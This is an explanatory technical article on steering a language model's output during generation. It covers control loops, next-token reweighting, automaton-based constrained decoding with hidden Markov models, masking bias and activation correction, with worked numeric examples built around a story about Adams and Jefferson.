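# Controlling a language model's output under several objectives at once during generation

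## What it means to control a language model while it writes

A language model produces text one small unit at a time. Controlling it during generation means measuring some property of the text as it appears and changing what comes next, without altering the model's weights, the numbers set by training. The mechanism that does this is called a controller, and the model it controls is called the base model. Users often have several requirements at once. For example, a reader who asks for a story usually wants it to be accurate, the right length and free of certain words, and a correction that helps with one of these can hurt another.

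The running example is a request for a short historical story that names John Adams and Thomas Jefferson, leaves out Benjamin Rush, gets its dates right and ends in a reconciliation. The two presidents fell out around the election of 1800 and began writing to each other again in 1812. But Rush, a friend of both, was the go-between, so an accurate account of the reconciliation would tend to mention him, which the request forbids.

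### Tokens, layers and activations

The units are tokens, which are words or parts of words. For any text so far, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A decoding rule picks one, often by a random draw with those probabilities, and adds it to the text. Then the model runs again on the longer text. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

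$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

where $x_{<i}$ stands for all the tokens before the $i$-th. In their survey of the field, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models*, write control as one extra symbol in each factor, $p(x_i \mid x_{<i}, C)$, where $C$ is the set of conditions. The notation is simple, but the base model supplies only the version without $C$.

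Within each run, the model turns every token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which mixes in information from earlier tokens. The vector at a given layer and position is called an activation. After the last layer, the activation at the final position determines the probabilities for the next token. *Controllable AI* (Amo Alonso and Pavone, 2026), a tutorial that treats generative models as systems for control engineers, gives the example of a travel assistant asking whether the user wants a morning or afternoon flight. At layer 8 the choice of the last token, "noon", is still generic, and by layer 24 it is more or less settled. A controller could therefore detect where a sentence is heading during this computation, before the model outputs the word.

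### The parts of a control loop

In control engineering, the system (older texts say "plant") is whatever needs controlling, here the base model together with the text in progress. The target, or set-point, is the value that the controlled property should have. A sensor measures that property, and an actuator changes something in the system. The error is the gap between the target and the sensor's reading, and a feedback law is the rule that turns the current reading into a correction.

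The story request needs several sensors, some much more reliable than others. A string search nearly always detects the names correctly, though it would miss a passage about "their old friend the Philadelphia doctor". Checking dates requires a sensor that can pick out a claim and look it up. The reconciliation is harder to check because it belongs at the end, so a sensor that runs on half a story has to predict whether it will happen. A controller's actuators might change token probabilities, activations, the choice among several candidate continuations, or the draft itself.

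Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *Right Token, Right Time*, built a loop small enough to write out in full. Their actuator is a steering vector, a direction added to activations to make some attribute of the output stronger or weaker, and their controller decides which tokens get the push when only a fixed fraction of them may. At each token $t$ the sensor measures how far the activation points in the wanted direction and expresses this in standard deviations from a typical value, $\hat{s}_t$. With a set-point $s^*$, the rest is

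$$e_t = s^* - \hat{s}_t,\qquad \bar{e}_t=(1-\beta)\,\bar{e}_{t-1}+\beta e_t,\qquad p_t = p_0+\kappa_p e_t+\kappa_i \bar{e}_t .$$

Here $e_t$ is the error, $\bar{e}_t$ is a running average of recent errors, and $p_t$, clipped to between 0 and 1, is the probability of pushing this token. The constants $\kappa_p$ and $\kappa_i$ set how strongly the controller reacts to the current error and to the average. Including the average makes a push more likely when the error persists. As an invented example, let $p_0=0.2$, $\kappa_p=0.1$, $\kappa_i=0.2$ and $\beta=0.1$, and suppose the current error is 1.5. If all earlier errors were zero, the average is 0.15 and the probability of a push is 0.38. If the error has been 1.5 for a long time, the average is also about 1.5 and the probability is 0.65.

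A simpler gate that reads only the current token can't distinguish those two cases. Eshraghi and colleagues found that, at equal budgets, their two gates, with and without memory, shifted behaviour more than the other budgeted methods, and that the one with memory was strongest when the budget was tight. They also proved that the loop is stable for a range of constants, but only under a linear approximation of how activations respond, not for the actual decoding process.

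### Open loop and closed loop

Control is open-loop when the action doesn't depend on the quantity it is supposed to regulate, as with a boiler on a timer that burns for two hours however warm the house is. A thermostat is closed-loop because it measures the temperature and acts on the reading. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a study of robot models, describes the usual practice of setting chosen neurons to a constant strength as open-loop. It reports that this often makes the robot worse at its task because the strength doesn't adapt as the scene changes. Its closed-loop replacement computes an error at every step, which is the target minus the measured value. To make a robot lift higher, for example, the target is twice the starting height.

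There is a neat argument for why a constant can fail on text. *Noise Out, Bias In* (2026) concerns diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage over several passes instead of adding tokens at the end. Let $p_t$ be the controlled quantity and suppose that it responds roughly linearly to a push of strength $\alpha$:

$$p_t=\gamma p_{t-1}+b\alpha+d$$

where $\gamma$ is how much carries over from the previous pass, $b$ is the sensitivity to the push and $d$ is the text's own drift. A constant push settles at $(b\alpha+d)/(1-\gamma)$, so it reaches a target $s^*$ only if $\alpha$ is at least $((1-\gamma)s^*-d)/b$. That threshold differs from text to text. With $\gamma=0.5$, $b=0.1$ and a target of 0.8, a text with drift 0.1 needs a strength of 3, and a text with drift −0.1 needs 5. If the first text turns to nonsense above 4, no single constant works for both. A controller that accumulates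 error finds 3 for one and 5 for the other without knowing either number beforehand. The argument does assume that the second text tolerates a push of 5. If it also breaks down at 4, feedback only finds the breaking point, and the paper accordingly reports its rate of invalid outputs next to its gains.

Ordinary decoding is hard to classify under these definitions. The model reads everything it has written so far before it picks the next token, which is feedback in one sense. *Taming AI Bots* (Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues, 2023) points out that any autoregressive model (one that feeds its own output back in as input) already runs a loop in the space of tokens. The paper distinguishes this fast loop from a slower one in which complete sentences are fed back and judged for their meaning. Amo Alonso and Pavone, however, call autoregressive decoding open-loop because each token is a local choice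 with no feedback on how the full text turns out, so early mistakes compound. Yet in a passage on training, they describe autoregressive inference as closed-loop.

The two descriptions are compatible because they refer to different quantities. A loop is closed with respect to an objective only if the correction depends on a measurement of that objective. Ordinary decoding is closed with respect to the text but open with respect to the objective. A base model halfway through the Adams story conditions on every word it has produced, but nothing has measured whether the dates are right or whether Rush has appeared.

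By this test, a prompt sent once, a constant steering vector and a permanent ban on the token "Rush" are all open-loop. Open-loop control can work well, as it does in heating timers, and the ban may too. A controller that uses the same actuator as the ban, but blocks "Rush" only when the text has just produced "Benjamin", is closed-loop because it first checks how close the text is to the forbidden name.

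### Where a controller can act

Amo Alonso and Pavone describe a model's activity along nested axes. A step on the depth axis is one layer. A step on the generation axis is one token, which requires a full pass through the layers. A step on the interaction axis is one exchange with the user, which requires a full generation. They add a token axis inside each layer, where information moves between positions, but that is mostly a matter of architecture design.

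A controller that works between layers can read and change activations directly, but its correction has only the rest of one pass to take effect. A controller that works between generation steps affects the rest of the text, because each token chosen changes the conditions for all later ones. A controller that works between exchanges sees only finished replies and can act only by sending another message. A user who writes back "you mentioned Rush, try again" is a controller of this kind, and Soatto and colleagues model conversation this way. The loops also interfere with one another. If the user decides halfway through that the story should end in 1804, the target changes for any controller that was steering the text toward the reconciliation. According to Amo Alonso and Pavone, the controllers they review were all designed one axis at a time, and nobody has yet combined them into a coordinated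 system.

Control during generation is an alternative to two more familiar methods, retraining, which changes the model's weights, and prompting, which changes its input. Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, sorted existing methods into those two and post-processing of finished text, which leaves no obvious place for corrections made in mid-sentence. Liang and colleagues include changes to activations and to decoding, which they group with prompting as methods for the inference stage, when the model is running. Amo Alonso and Pavone argue for the newer methods on the grounds that retraining alone can't certify that a model meets real requirements, because these depend on the user, the task and the setting, and no training procedure can list them in advance. A well-trained model will often satisfy the Adams request from the prompt alone, but neither training nor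 the prompt checks the result.

### Early history

By 2017 researchers were using weighted decoding, which raises the scores of wanted words at each step but often makes the text less fluent. In 2019 Subramani and colleagues steered a frozen recurrent network, an older design than today's models, to reproduce chosen sentences. *Harnessing the Latent Space* (2026) notes that precise control was still far out of reach at the time, mainly because the language models were poor. Also in 2019, Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, in *Plug and Play Language Models*, attached small classifiers and topic word lists to GPT-2, a model of 345 million parameters. At every token, gradients from the classifier or word list pushed the stored activations toward the wanted attribute, a second term pulled them back toward fluent text, and a strength setting adjusted the balance. With the best of several samples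 selected, the share of passages that human judges found on topic rose from 11.1% to 51.7%. Researchers adopted the vocabulary of control theory later, though feedback as a general principle goes back to Norbert Wiener's cybernetics of 1948. Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues (2026), in *When control meets large language models*, date the accelerating convergence of the two fields from 2023. That year, Bhargava and colleagues treated the prompt as a control signal and asked which outputs it could reach. For passages of Wikipedia text, they found that prompts of at most ten tokens could produce the correct next token at least 97% of the time.

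### Reweighting the next token

Many controllers that act on token probabilities use or approximate one rule. Write $a$ for the goal. Then

$$P_{\text{new}}(x_i)\;\propto\; P_{\text{old}}(x_i)\times P(a \mid x_{1:i})$$

A token's new probability is proportional to its old probability times the chance that the finished text meets the goal if that token comes next. Yang and Klein (2021) derive this relation directly from Bayes' rule in *FUDGE*.

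Suppose the story opens with "The morning was", and the user has also asked for a sombre first scene.

| Next token | Old probability | Chance of a sombre scene | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sunny | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| rainy | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.69 |
| mild | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.14 |

The products add up to 0.35, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. "Sunny" keeps some probability because one in ten sunny openings still turns sombre.

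The 0.35 is the chance that the base model, left alone from this point, would produce a sombre scene. A function that returns this chance for any partial text is an example of a value function, which estimates the score that the finished text will get. The rule multiplies each token's probability by the value after the token divided by the value before it. For "rainy", this ratio is 0.8/0.35, or about 2.3. Control engineers usually express the same idea as a cost still to come, and Amo Alonso and Pavone note that solving for it exactly over a real model's states is intractable in general.

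Controllers therefore estimate this probability, and their errors come from the estimate. With exact values, the rule would always meet the goal. If the text did begin with "sunny", later steps would steer it into the one continuation in ten that succeeds, and any token that made failure certain would get probability zero. Yang and Klein trained their predictor on finished texts cut off at every possible point, labelling each fragment by how its full text turned out. For speed, they scored only the 200 most likely tokens at each step. They name both approximations as reasons why their method can't guarantee the goal. In their hardest test, a model had to complete a couplet from a Shakespeare sonnet in correct metre, with a rhyme, at the end of a sentence. The base model never succeeded, a version fine-tuned for the task succeeded 21% of the time, and the reweighted model succeeded 44% of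 the time. In one couplet, the line needed a rhyme for "fear" on its tenth syllable. The model could have written "clear" after the seventh, but the forecast led it to write "pretty" first, which put "clear" in the right place.

One can add a second goal by also multiplying by the chance that it will be met, which is valid if the goals are independent given the text so far. Yang and Klein did this with separate predictors for metre, rhyme and sentence ending. Suppose two goals each have a chance of 0.5 after some token. The product is 0.25, but the true joint chance is 0.5 if the same continuations satisfy both goals, and zero if no continuation satisfies both. In the Adams story, the goals of leaving out Rush and telling truthfully how the friendship resumed are not independent.

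The usual measure of how far a controller has moved the model is the KL divergence, the average of $\ln(P_{\text{new}}/P_{\text{old}})$ weighted by the new probabilities. It is zero if nothing has changed and about 0.40 for the weather example. Over the whole first scene, exact reweighting gives a divergence of $-\ln 0.35$, or about 1.05, which is the smallest possible for any method that makes the sombre scene certain. Many methods penalize this divergence to keep the text fluent, as Dathathri and colleagues did. Amo Alonso and Pavone observe that, in training, the penalty limits drift but doesn't repair a reward that is out of date or open to exploitation.

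### Hard constraints, soft objectives and trade-offs

A hard constraint is a requirement that the output either meets or fails. A soft objective is a quantity to raise or lower, and a controller can trade some of it for something else. Liang and colleagues separate the two by subject matter, putting words, length and format under hard control and sentiment, style, topic and safety under soft control. That mostly works, but the dates in the Adams story are an exception, because a date is a matter of meaning and is still either right or wrong.

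A controller's guarantees depend more on when a violation can be detected than on how the constraint is labelled. Yang and Klein use the term "prefix-checkable" for constraints that a program can enforce word by word, by never choosing a word that breaks them. The ban on Rush's name is of this kind. The requirement that Jefferson appear does not fully qualify, because no single word violates it and the failure can be detected only when the story ends without him. No such check exists for a sombre mood or a convincing reconciliation, so the controller has to forecast whether the story will achieve them.

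With soft objectives, we need to know which combinations are achievable. The Pareto frontier is the set of outcomes in which no objective can improve without another getting worse. In the sentiment experiment by Dathathri and colleagues, for example, human judges assessed whether passages had the requested sentiment and rated their fluency from 1 to 5.

| Method | Requested sentiment | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
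| Base model, one sample | 19.3% | 3.54 |
| Base model, best of several samples | 41.5% | 3.65 |
| Steered, one sample | 39.6% | 2.79 |
| Steered, best of several samples | 73.7% | 3.29 |

On average (individual fluency ratings varied by about a point), drawing several unsteered samples and keeping the best one did slightly better on sentiment and much better on fluency than steering a single sample, so single-sample steering isn't on the frontier. The frontier consists of the two methods that select among samples, and choosing between them means deciding how much fluency to give up for stronger sentiment. Selection takes extra computation, which is another objective that the table leaves out. It also works only if the base model produces the desired text often enough for it to appear among the samples. On topic control, where on-topic passages were rarer to begin with, selection alone raised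 the share of on-topic passages from 11.1% to only 15.8%, while steering a single sample raised it to 46.9%.

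## Including required words and excluding forbidden ones

When a requirement concerns particular words, a controller can calculate the chance that the text will still meet it after each possible next token, and reweight the tokens by that chance. Zhang, Kung and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models*, did this for a wide range of requirements with a system called Ctrl-G. It extends their earlier method, GeLaTo, which could only require that the text include given keywords.

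### From a phrase to a probability

Ctrl-G represents a requirement as a deterministic finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that reads a text token by token and accepts or rejects it according to the state it ends in. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a text that must contain "gets cold". The machine starts in state A, moves to state B when it reads "gets", and moves from B to state C if the next token is "cold". Another "gets" keeps it in B, and any other token returns it to A. Once the machine reaches C, the only accepting state, it stays there. Swapping the accepting and rejecting states forbids the phrase instead, so the same kind of machine can require "John Adams" or ban "Benjamin Rush".

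The automaton tracks exactly which required phrases the text already contains, but not how likely a missing phrase is to appear later. The base model can't easily supply that probability either, because computing it requires adding up the probabilities of exponentially many continuations. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) proves that even a simpler-looking task, finding the single most probable text when each position has a fixed list of allowed tokens, is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case in reasonable time.

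Ctrl-G approximates the base model with a simpler one, a hidden Markov model (HMM). An HMM is always in one of $h$ hidden states. At each step it moves to a new state according to one table of probabilities and emits a token according to another. Its future output depends only on its current hidden state, whereas a language model's depends on all the preceding text. Zhang and colleagues sampled 5 million texts from a base model with 7 billion parameters and fitted an HMM to them with 32,768 hidden states and about 2 billion parameters. They call this step distillation, and it doesn't have to be repeated for the same base model when the requirements change.

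Let $V_t(z,s)$ be the chance that the text will end in an accepting state, given that after $t$ tokens the HMM is in state $z$ and the automaton in state $s$. At the maximum length $n$, this is 1 if $s$ accepts and 0 if it doesn't. The controller works backwards from there:

$$V_t(z,s)=\sum_{z'}p(z'\mid z)\sum_{x}p(x\mid z')\,V_{t+1}\big(z',\delta(s,x)\big)$$

where $\delta(s,x)$ is the automaton's state after it reads token $x$. The controller fills in this whole table before the base model writes anything. During generation it averages the table over the hidden states that fit the text so far, once for each candidate token, and enters the result in the reweighting rule, where Yang and Klein used a trained predictor.

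Ctrl-G can guarantee that the text meets the requirement because it uses the automaton to assign zero probability to any token that would make failure certain. A poorly fitted HMM will make the text clumsier, but the guarantee still holds as long as the HMM gives every token some probability.

### How the pressure grows

Suppose, as a simplification, that a required word has a 0.05 chance of appearing at each of the 10 remaining positions, whatever comes before it. The chance that it appears at least once is $1-0.95^{10}$, or about 0.40. If the word comes next, the requirement is certain to be met, so the rule divides the word's probability by 0.40, raising it from 0.05 to about 0.125. Each time the word doesn't appear, fewer positions remain, and the same calculation raises its probability more.

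| Positions left | Chance that the word still appears | Word's new probability at this position |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.92 | 0.054 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 1 |

If the required word has not yet appeared, the controller hardly intervenes with 50 positions left but allows only that word with one left. Starting from 10 positions, only about 8% of texts would reach the last one without the word. A controller that only blocked tokens after which success was impossible would not intervene at the first nine positions, and it would have to force the word in at the end of 63% of its texts.

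Zhang and colleagues compare Ctrl-G with software that only blocks tokens, using a sentence that has to end in "in the park". The token-blocking software wrote a fragment about a suspect's silhouette and added the phrase after a full stop. Ctrl-G wrote "A man and a woman are walking in the park". A word's probability depends heavily on context, and Ctrl-G's HMM captures some of this dependence. Ctrl-G therefore also raises the probability of words such as "walking", which make the required phrase a natural continuation.

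### Tests of Ctrl-G

CommonGen is a benchmark in which a model must write a sentence containing three to five given words, in any inflected form. With GPT-2 large as the base model, Ctrl-G used all the words in 100% of its sentences. The rate was 98.8% for a heuristic search method and 47.0% for Yang and Klein's trained predictor, although the base models for both had been trained on the task. Ctrl-G's sentences also overlapped more with human-written ones, with a BLEU score of 31.5, compared with 28.2 for the heuristic search and 24.6 for the predictor.

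In a second test, language models wrote passages that continued a story or fit into the middle of one. In the hardest setting, each passage had to include one to three given phrases and stay within a given word count range. Human annotators, who didn't know the requirements, rated the passages' quality from 1 to 5.

| System | Continuation: requirements met | Quality | Insertion: requirements met | Quality |
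|---|---|---|---|---|
| TULU2 (7 billion parameters), instructions only | 1% | 3.88 | 3% | 2.74 |
| GPT-4, instructions only | 59% | 4.26 | 27% | 3.10 |
| TULU2 with Ctrl-G | 100% | 3.96 | 100% | 3.59 |

Ctrl-G lost little quality by meeting the requirements, since it scored 4.13 for continuations and 3.77 for insertions without any. The comparison isn't entirely fair to GPT-4. Every system drew 128 samples and kept the most probable one, but a string search and a word count could have discarded GPT-4's failures first. Since GPT-4 passed 59% of the time, redrawing would probably have closed much of the gap on continuations. It would have helped the small model far less, because that model passed only 1% of the time. GPT-4 also dates from 2023, so its pass rates are weak evidence about current models, whereas Ctrl-G's guarantee doesn't depend on how well the base model follows instructions.

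### Several words at once

Ctrl-G imposes several requirements at once by intersecting their automata. The combined automaton runs them all in parallel and accepts a text only if each one accepts it. The table $V$ then holds the probability of meeting every requirement. This probability is exact for the HMM, but the HMM only approximates the base model.

Multiplying the chances of meeting each requirement, as Yang and Klein did, would be simpler, but it is exact only when the requirements are independent. Two required words are not independent if, for example, each has a 0.05 chance of appearing at any given position and no position can hold both.

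| Positions left | Product of the separate chances | True joint chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.161 | 0.151 |
| 2 | 0.0095 | 0.0050 |
| 1 | 0.0025 | 0 |

The product of the two required words' separate probabilities is nearly the probability that both will appear when many positions remain, but it is badly wrong when few remain. With one position left and both words missing, success is impossible, yet the product is still positive. A controller that used the joint probability would never reach this point, because with two positions left and both words missing, it would allow only those two words.

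To give the exact answer, the automaton's state must record which required words have appeared so far. For $k$ words in any order, this takes $2^k$ states, which is 4 for Adams and Jefferson but 1,024 for ten words. Words that span several tokens need more. If the words must come in a fixed order, $k+1$ states are enough, because the state only has to record how many have appeared. Zhang and colleagues used this shortcut to fill gaps in stories, treating the surviving text as a series of required phrases. With 13% of the text missing, Ctrl-G did about as well as a model trained for the task, and with 40% missing it scored higher (BLEU scores of 57.2 versus 53.8). A list of forbidden single-token words needs only one state besides the rejecting one, because a single violation is enough to reject the text.

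Zhang and colleagues found that time per token grew roughly in line with the size of the automaton. Patel and Damiano (2026), in *Exact Constrained Decoding for Sequence Models*, catalogue eleven kinds of constraint and give the same warning about combining them, because the sizes of the automata multiply in the worst case.

A nondeterministic automaton can represent some constraints with exponentially fewer states than a deterministic one, because it can be in several states at once. *Provably Tractable NFA-Constrained Language Generation via HMMs* (Sun and Meel, 2026) gives the example of requiring "Alice" and "Bob" to occur two positions apart. As the required distance grows, a deterministic automaton has to record more of the recent text. However, one sentence may take several routes through a nondeterministic automaton, and calculating the exact probability of meeting the constraint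 without counting that sentence more than once is intractable in general. Sun and Meel estimate the probability by sampling, with a proven bound on the error. Nondeterminism doesn't help when $k$ words are required in any order, because the automaton still needs $2^k$ states.

Other work covers more kinds of requirements and generators. *Tractable Hierarchical Control of Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) adds a stack to the automaton to handle nested structure such as matching brackets. *Meta-Ctrl* (2026) applies Ctrl-G to robot plans and separates the spelling of a command from the rules about which actions may follow which. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026) applies automata to diffusion models. The HMM's size is also a problem. *Norm-Q* (2025), which develops a way to compress the HMM, describes a version that has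 223 million parameters even with only 4,096 hidden states, compared with 774 million parameters in the base model.

### Wrong and contradictory requirements

If no text can meet all the requirements, the probability of meeting them all is zero before the first token, so an exact controller can report the conflict without generating anything. Patel and Damiano tested this on synthetic sequences of activity labels rather than on language. An HMM had to recover the labels from noisy observations. They kept the fitted HMM fixed, changed only the rules, and decoded 150 sequences under each set of rules.

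| Rules supplied | Labels correct | Sequences obeying the supplied rules | Sequences obeying the true rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 98.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Ordering rules left out | 98.0% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Two activities in the wrong order | 92.8% | 100% | 0% |
| Contradictory | none returned | none returned | none returned |

The contradictory rules required two activities, each before the other, and the decoder returned no path in any of the 150 attempts. I would worry more about the row above, where the decoder followed its instructions perfectly and got most labels right but produced no valid sequence. Nothing in its output would have alerted a user. Mistaken rules also turned up in real data. When Patel and Damiano derived rules from recordings of people's activities at home, the true activities on 23 of 147 test days broke them.

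A search that finds no valid sequence proves that the constraints are contradictory only if the search is exact. On fruit-fly genes, Patel and Damiano also tried a beam search, which keeps a limited number of partial sequences (here, 32). It found no valid sequence in 8 of 600 attempts with one scoring model and 28 of 600 with another, although valid sequences existed every time.

An automaton would detect no conflict in the Adams story, because many texts name both presidents and leave out Rush. The ban is in tension with the historical record, which the automaton doesn't represent.

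### How masking distorts the text

Many systems in use mask tokens. At each step, they set the probability of every rule-breaking token to zero and rescale the rest, without estimating what will come later. Suppose the story has reached "They owed their reconciliation to", and the base model continues with "Benjamin" (0.6) or "a mutual friend" (0.4). After "Benjamin", it writes "Rush" with probability 0.95 and "Franklin" with probability 0.05. If "Rush" is forbidden, the mask removes it only after "Benjamin" has been chosen, when "Franklin" is the only option left. As a result, 60% of the stories credit the reconciliation to Franklin, who had died in 1790. Exact reweighting compares 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03 for Franklin with 0.4 for the mutual friend, so after rescaling, Franklin appears in only 7% of stories.

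The allowed tokens have a total probability, $Z$, of only 0.05 at that moment, which is a warning sign. A controller can use $Z$ by writing several drafts in parallel, weighting each by its $Z$ at every step, and then copying the heavily weighted drafts and dropping the others. This method, called sequential Monte Carlo, recovers the correct 7% with enough drafts. But to calculate $Z$, the controller has to check every token in the vocabulary, often more than 100,000.

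Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling*, avoid most of those checks. Their sampler draws a token from the base model and checks only that one. If it breaks the rule, the sampler removes it and draws again from the rest. The first token to pass has exactly the distribution that masking would give, so this step saves time but does nothing about the distortion. To correct that, the sampler continues until a second token passes and estimates

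$$\hat Z=\frac{1-\psi_0}{n+1}$$

where $\psi_0$ is the total probability of the tokens rejected before the first pass and $n$ is the number of rejections in both rounds. After "Benjamin", the sampler draws "Rush" first in 95% of runs and gets an estimate of 0.025. In the remaining runs it gets 0.5 or 1. The average is exactly 0.05, and the weighting needs only an estimate that is right on average.

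On a pattern-matching task, the sampler without the correction took 0.13 seconds per text, compared with 6.91 for full masking, and lost no accuracy. It typically checked two or three tokens per step. Adding the correction, with five weighted drafts, raised accuracy from 18% to 53% on a task about inferring goals and from 78% to 90% on writing JSON, a structured data format. The correction made no real difference for molecules or pattern matching. For database queries, accuracy with the correction was 60.8%, hardly better than the 60.0% from writing ten whole queries and discarding the invalid ones.

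Masking can also fail to include a required word. A mask can stop the story from ending before Jefferson appears, but the story may still reach its length limit without him. Dang, Song and colleagues (2026) write in *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* that, as far as they know, all the widely used tools have this problem. Their mask works backwards from the length limit and blocks any token that would leave too little room for the required words. A second version adds an HMM, as Ctrl-G does, and uses the combination to propose tokens for the weighted drafts, so it needs fewer drafts to get close to the correct distribution.

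### When constraints harm answers

Several studies since 2024 have found that models reason less accurately when they must answer in a strict format. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, argue that the request for the format does most of the damage and the mask very little. Part of their case is a short proof. Masking divides the probability of any permitted answer $Y$ by the share of probability allowed at each step along the way:

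$$P_{\text{mask}}(Y)=\frac{P(Y)}{\prod_t Z_t}\;\ge\;P(Y)$$

Every $Z_t$ is at most 1, so a correct answer that the rules permit can't become less likely if the prompt and the preceding reasoning stay the same.

This is consistent with the distortion described above. In the Franklin example, the mask leaves "a mutual friend" at 40%, and Franklin gains all the probability that Rush loses. The example also does not meet the proof's condition, because the user has forbidden the most natural true answer.

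The experiments mostly support the argument. One task was to join the last letters of four names. SmolLM3-3B, a small open model, got 0.2% right when it had to reason inside JSON and 53.6% when it reasoned freely and put only the answer in JSON. A mask on the format changed neither score. A rule that the answer must have exactly four letters raised the second score to 63.4%, and the same rule raised Llama3-8B's score from 53.6% to 71.0%. The rule helped when, for example, a model had correctly listed the letters o, y, a, a but then written "oya".

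Constraints on the reasoning are less dependable. Forcing models to begin with "Let's think step by step" generally helped, but it lowered one model's accuracy on competition mathematics by 6.6%. Zhang and colleagues had earlier tested 293 school mathematics problems where their base model ignored some of the numbers given. Requiring those numbers in the working raised accuracy from 24.9% to 28.3%.

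### Forbidding a word and forbidding an idea

A model that can't use a word can usually express the same meaning with another. Nguyen and colleagues had models classify film reviews as positive or negative, but blocked those two words and allowed only substitutes such as "enjoyable" and "disappointing". The best model's accuracy fell from 94.6% to 85.8%. Nguyen and colleagues consider this promising for content filters, since the model stays useful without the prohibited words. The result also suggests that blocking words isn't enough to suppress an idea, although the test made substitution easy by supplying the alternatives.

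Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Controllable Text Generation with Language Constraints*, tried to forbid whole categories. In one example, they asked GPT-3, an early large model, to list British citizens without mentioning any politician, and it named a prime minister. Their controller prompts the base model for examples of the forbidden category, stores them, and lowers the score of any token that would begin or continue a stored name. Text generated with the controller followed the instructions and stayed on topic about 10 percentage points more often than GPT-3's.

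This reduces the idea to a list of words again. The list misses politicians who aren't on it and those whom the text describes without naming. The benchmark can't detect the second kind of failure either, because it checks the output against names from a database. In the Adams story, one could add "Dr. Rush" and "the Philadelphia doctor" to the ban, but there will always be another description. Excluding every reference to Rush requires a sensor that responds to meaning, but such a sensor makes mistakes, so the controller can no longer guarantee the result.

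## Holding one attribute within bounds by correcting activations

Nobody can list every toxic sentence in advance, as one can list the spellings of "Benjamin Rush", but a model's activations differ measurably between writing an insult and writing a compliment. Cheng and Amo Alonso (2024) built a controller, *LiSeCo*, on this kind of difference. At each layer, a linear probe turns the activation into a score for one attribute, such as toxicity or negativity. If the score falls outside a permitted range, the controller adds to the activation the smallest vector that brings the score back within it. Otherwise, it leaves the activation unchanged.

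### The smallest correction

A linear probe consists of weights $W$, one for each number in the activation $x$, and its reading is the weighted sum $W^\top x$. Suppose the reading exceeds an upper limit $m$. The controller needs the shortest vector $\theta$ for which $W^\top(x+\theta)=m$. Any $\theta$ splits into a part that points along $W$ and a part at right angles to it. The part at right angles makes $\theta$ longer without changing the reading, so the shortest vector has none of it and must equal $cW$ for some number $c$. Substituting this gives $c\,\lVert W\rVert^2=m-W^\top x$, and therefore

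$$\theta=\frac{m-W^\top x}{\lVert W\rVert^2}\,W .$$

This example uses an activation with two numbers, though real ones contain thousands. Let the probe be (3, 4), the activation (2, 0.5), and the upper limit 5. The reading is 6 + 2 = 8, which is 3 above the limit. The squared length of the probe is 25, so $c$ is −3/25, or −0.12, and the correction is (−0.36, −0.48). The new activation is (1.64, 0.02), and its reading is exactly 5. The correction has length 0.6, which is smaller than the shift needed when changing only the second number (0.75) or only the first (1).

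The same formula, with the lower limit in place of $m$, corrects readings that are too low. In the experiments the probe outputs a probability, so the controller first converts the limit $p$ to the raw scale as $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. The best setting capped the probability at 0.005, or about −5.3 on that scale.

Ideally, the controller would choose the corrections for all layers together, since a correction at layer 8 changes what layer 9 receives. Layers are too nonlinear to solve this joint problem exactly, so Cheng and Amo Alonso compute each layer's correction separately, which takes almost no time. The corrections may add up to more than necessary, but the probe's reading at every controlled layer is still guaranteed to end up inside the band, apart from rounding error.

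### What a constant vector does instead

Most activation steering adds the same vector every time. The vector usually comes from running the model on two contrasting sets of texts, averaging the activations in each set, and subtracting one average from the other. Activation Addition (ActAdd) needs only a pair of prompts, such as "hate" and "love", and multiplies the difference between their activations by a strength setting.

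Suppose someone had tuned a constant vector on the example above and arrived at (−0.36, −0.48). It lowers every reading by 3.

| Reading before | After the constant vector | After LiSeCo (limit 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 | 2 |
| 8 | 5 | 5 |
| 12 | 9 | 5 |

The constant vector disturbs a text that needed no correction and fails to bring the worst one within the limit. However, Cheng and Amo Alonso also consider the reverse problem, which fixes the length of the push and minimizes the probe's reading. The solution is always a push of full length directly against the probe's direction, whatever the activation. A constant vector along that direction is therefore optimal when the amount of disturbance is fixed and there is no particular target for the reading.

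### Tests on toxicity, sentiment and language

Cheng and Amo Alonso tested LiSeCo on Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-2b and Mistral-7B, correcting activations at every layer from about the eighth onward. They trained the toxicity probes on 24,000 online comments and the sentiment probes on 24,000 reviews and tweets, using scores from existing text classifiers as labels. On held-out texts, the toxicity probes were about 90% accurate and the sentiment probes about 80%. Probes that distinguished English from Spanish were almost always correct in the middle layers.

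The toxicity and sentiment tests used only harmless ten-word openings. The uncontrolled model had continued half of these with toxic or negative text and half without. There were 500 openings per model for sentiment but only 160 to 186 for toxicity, because the models seldom continued harmless openings with toxic text. The language test used 100 English and 100 Spanish openings, all to be continued in Spanish.

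Cheng and Amo Alonso set narrow bands at many points between 0 and 1, and on every model the corrected readings fell inside them, as the formula requires. Control over the text itself was less precise. Lower bands produced fewer toxic or negative continuations on all three models, but no setting eliminated them all, and the controller could move sentiment over a wider range than toxicity. Control worked best for language. A separate classifier put the average probability that a continuation was in Spanish at 0.987 for Llama, 0.913 for Gemma and 0.988 for Mistral.

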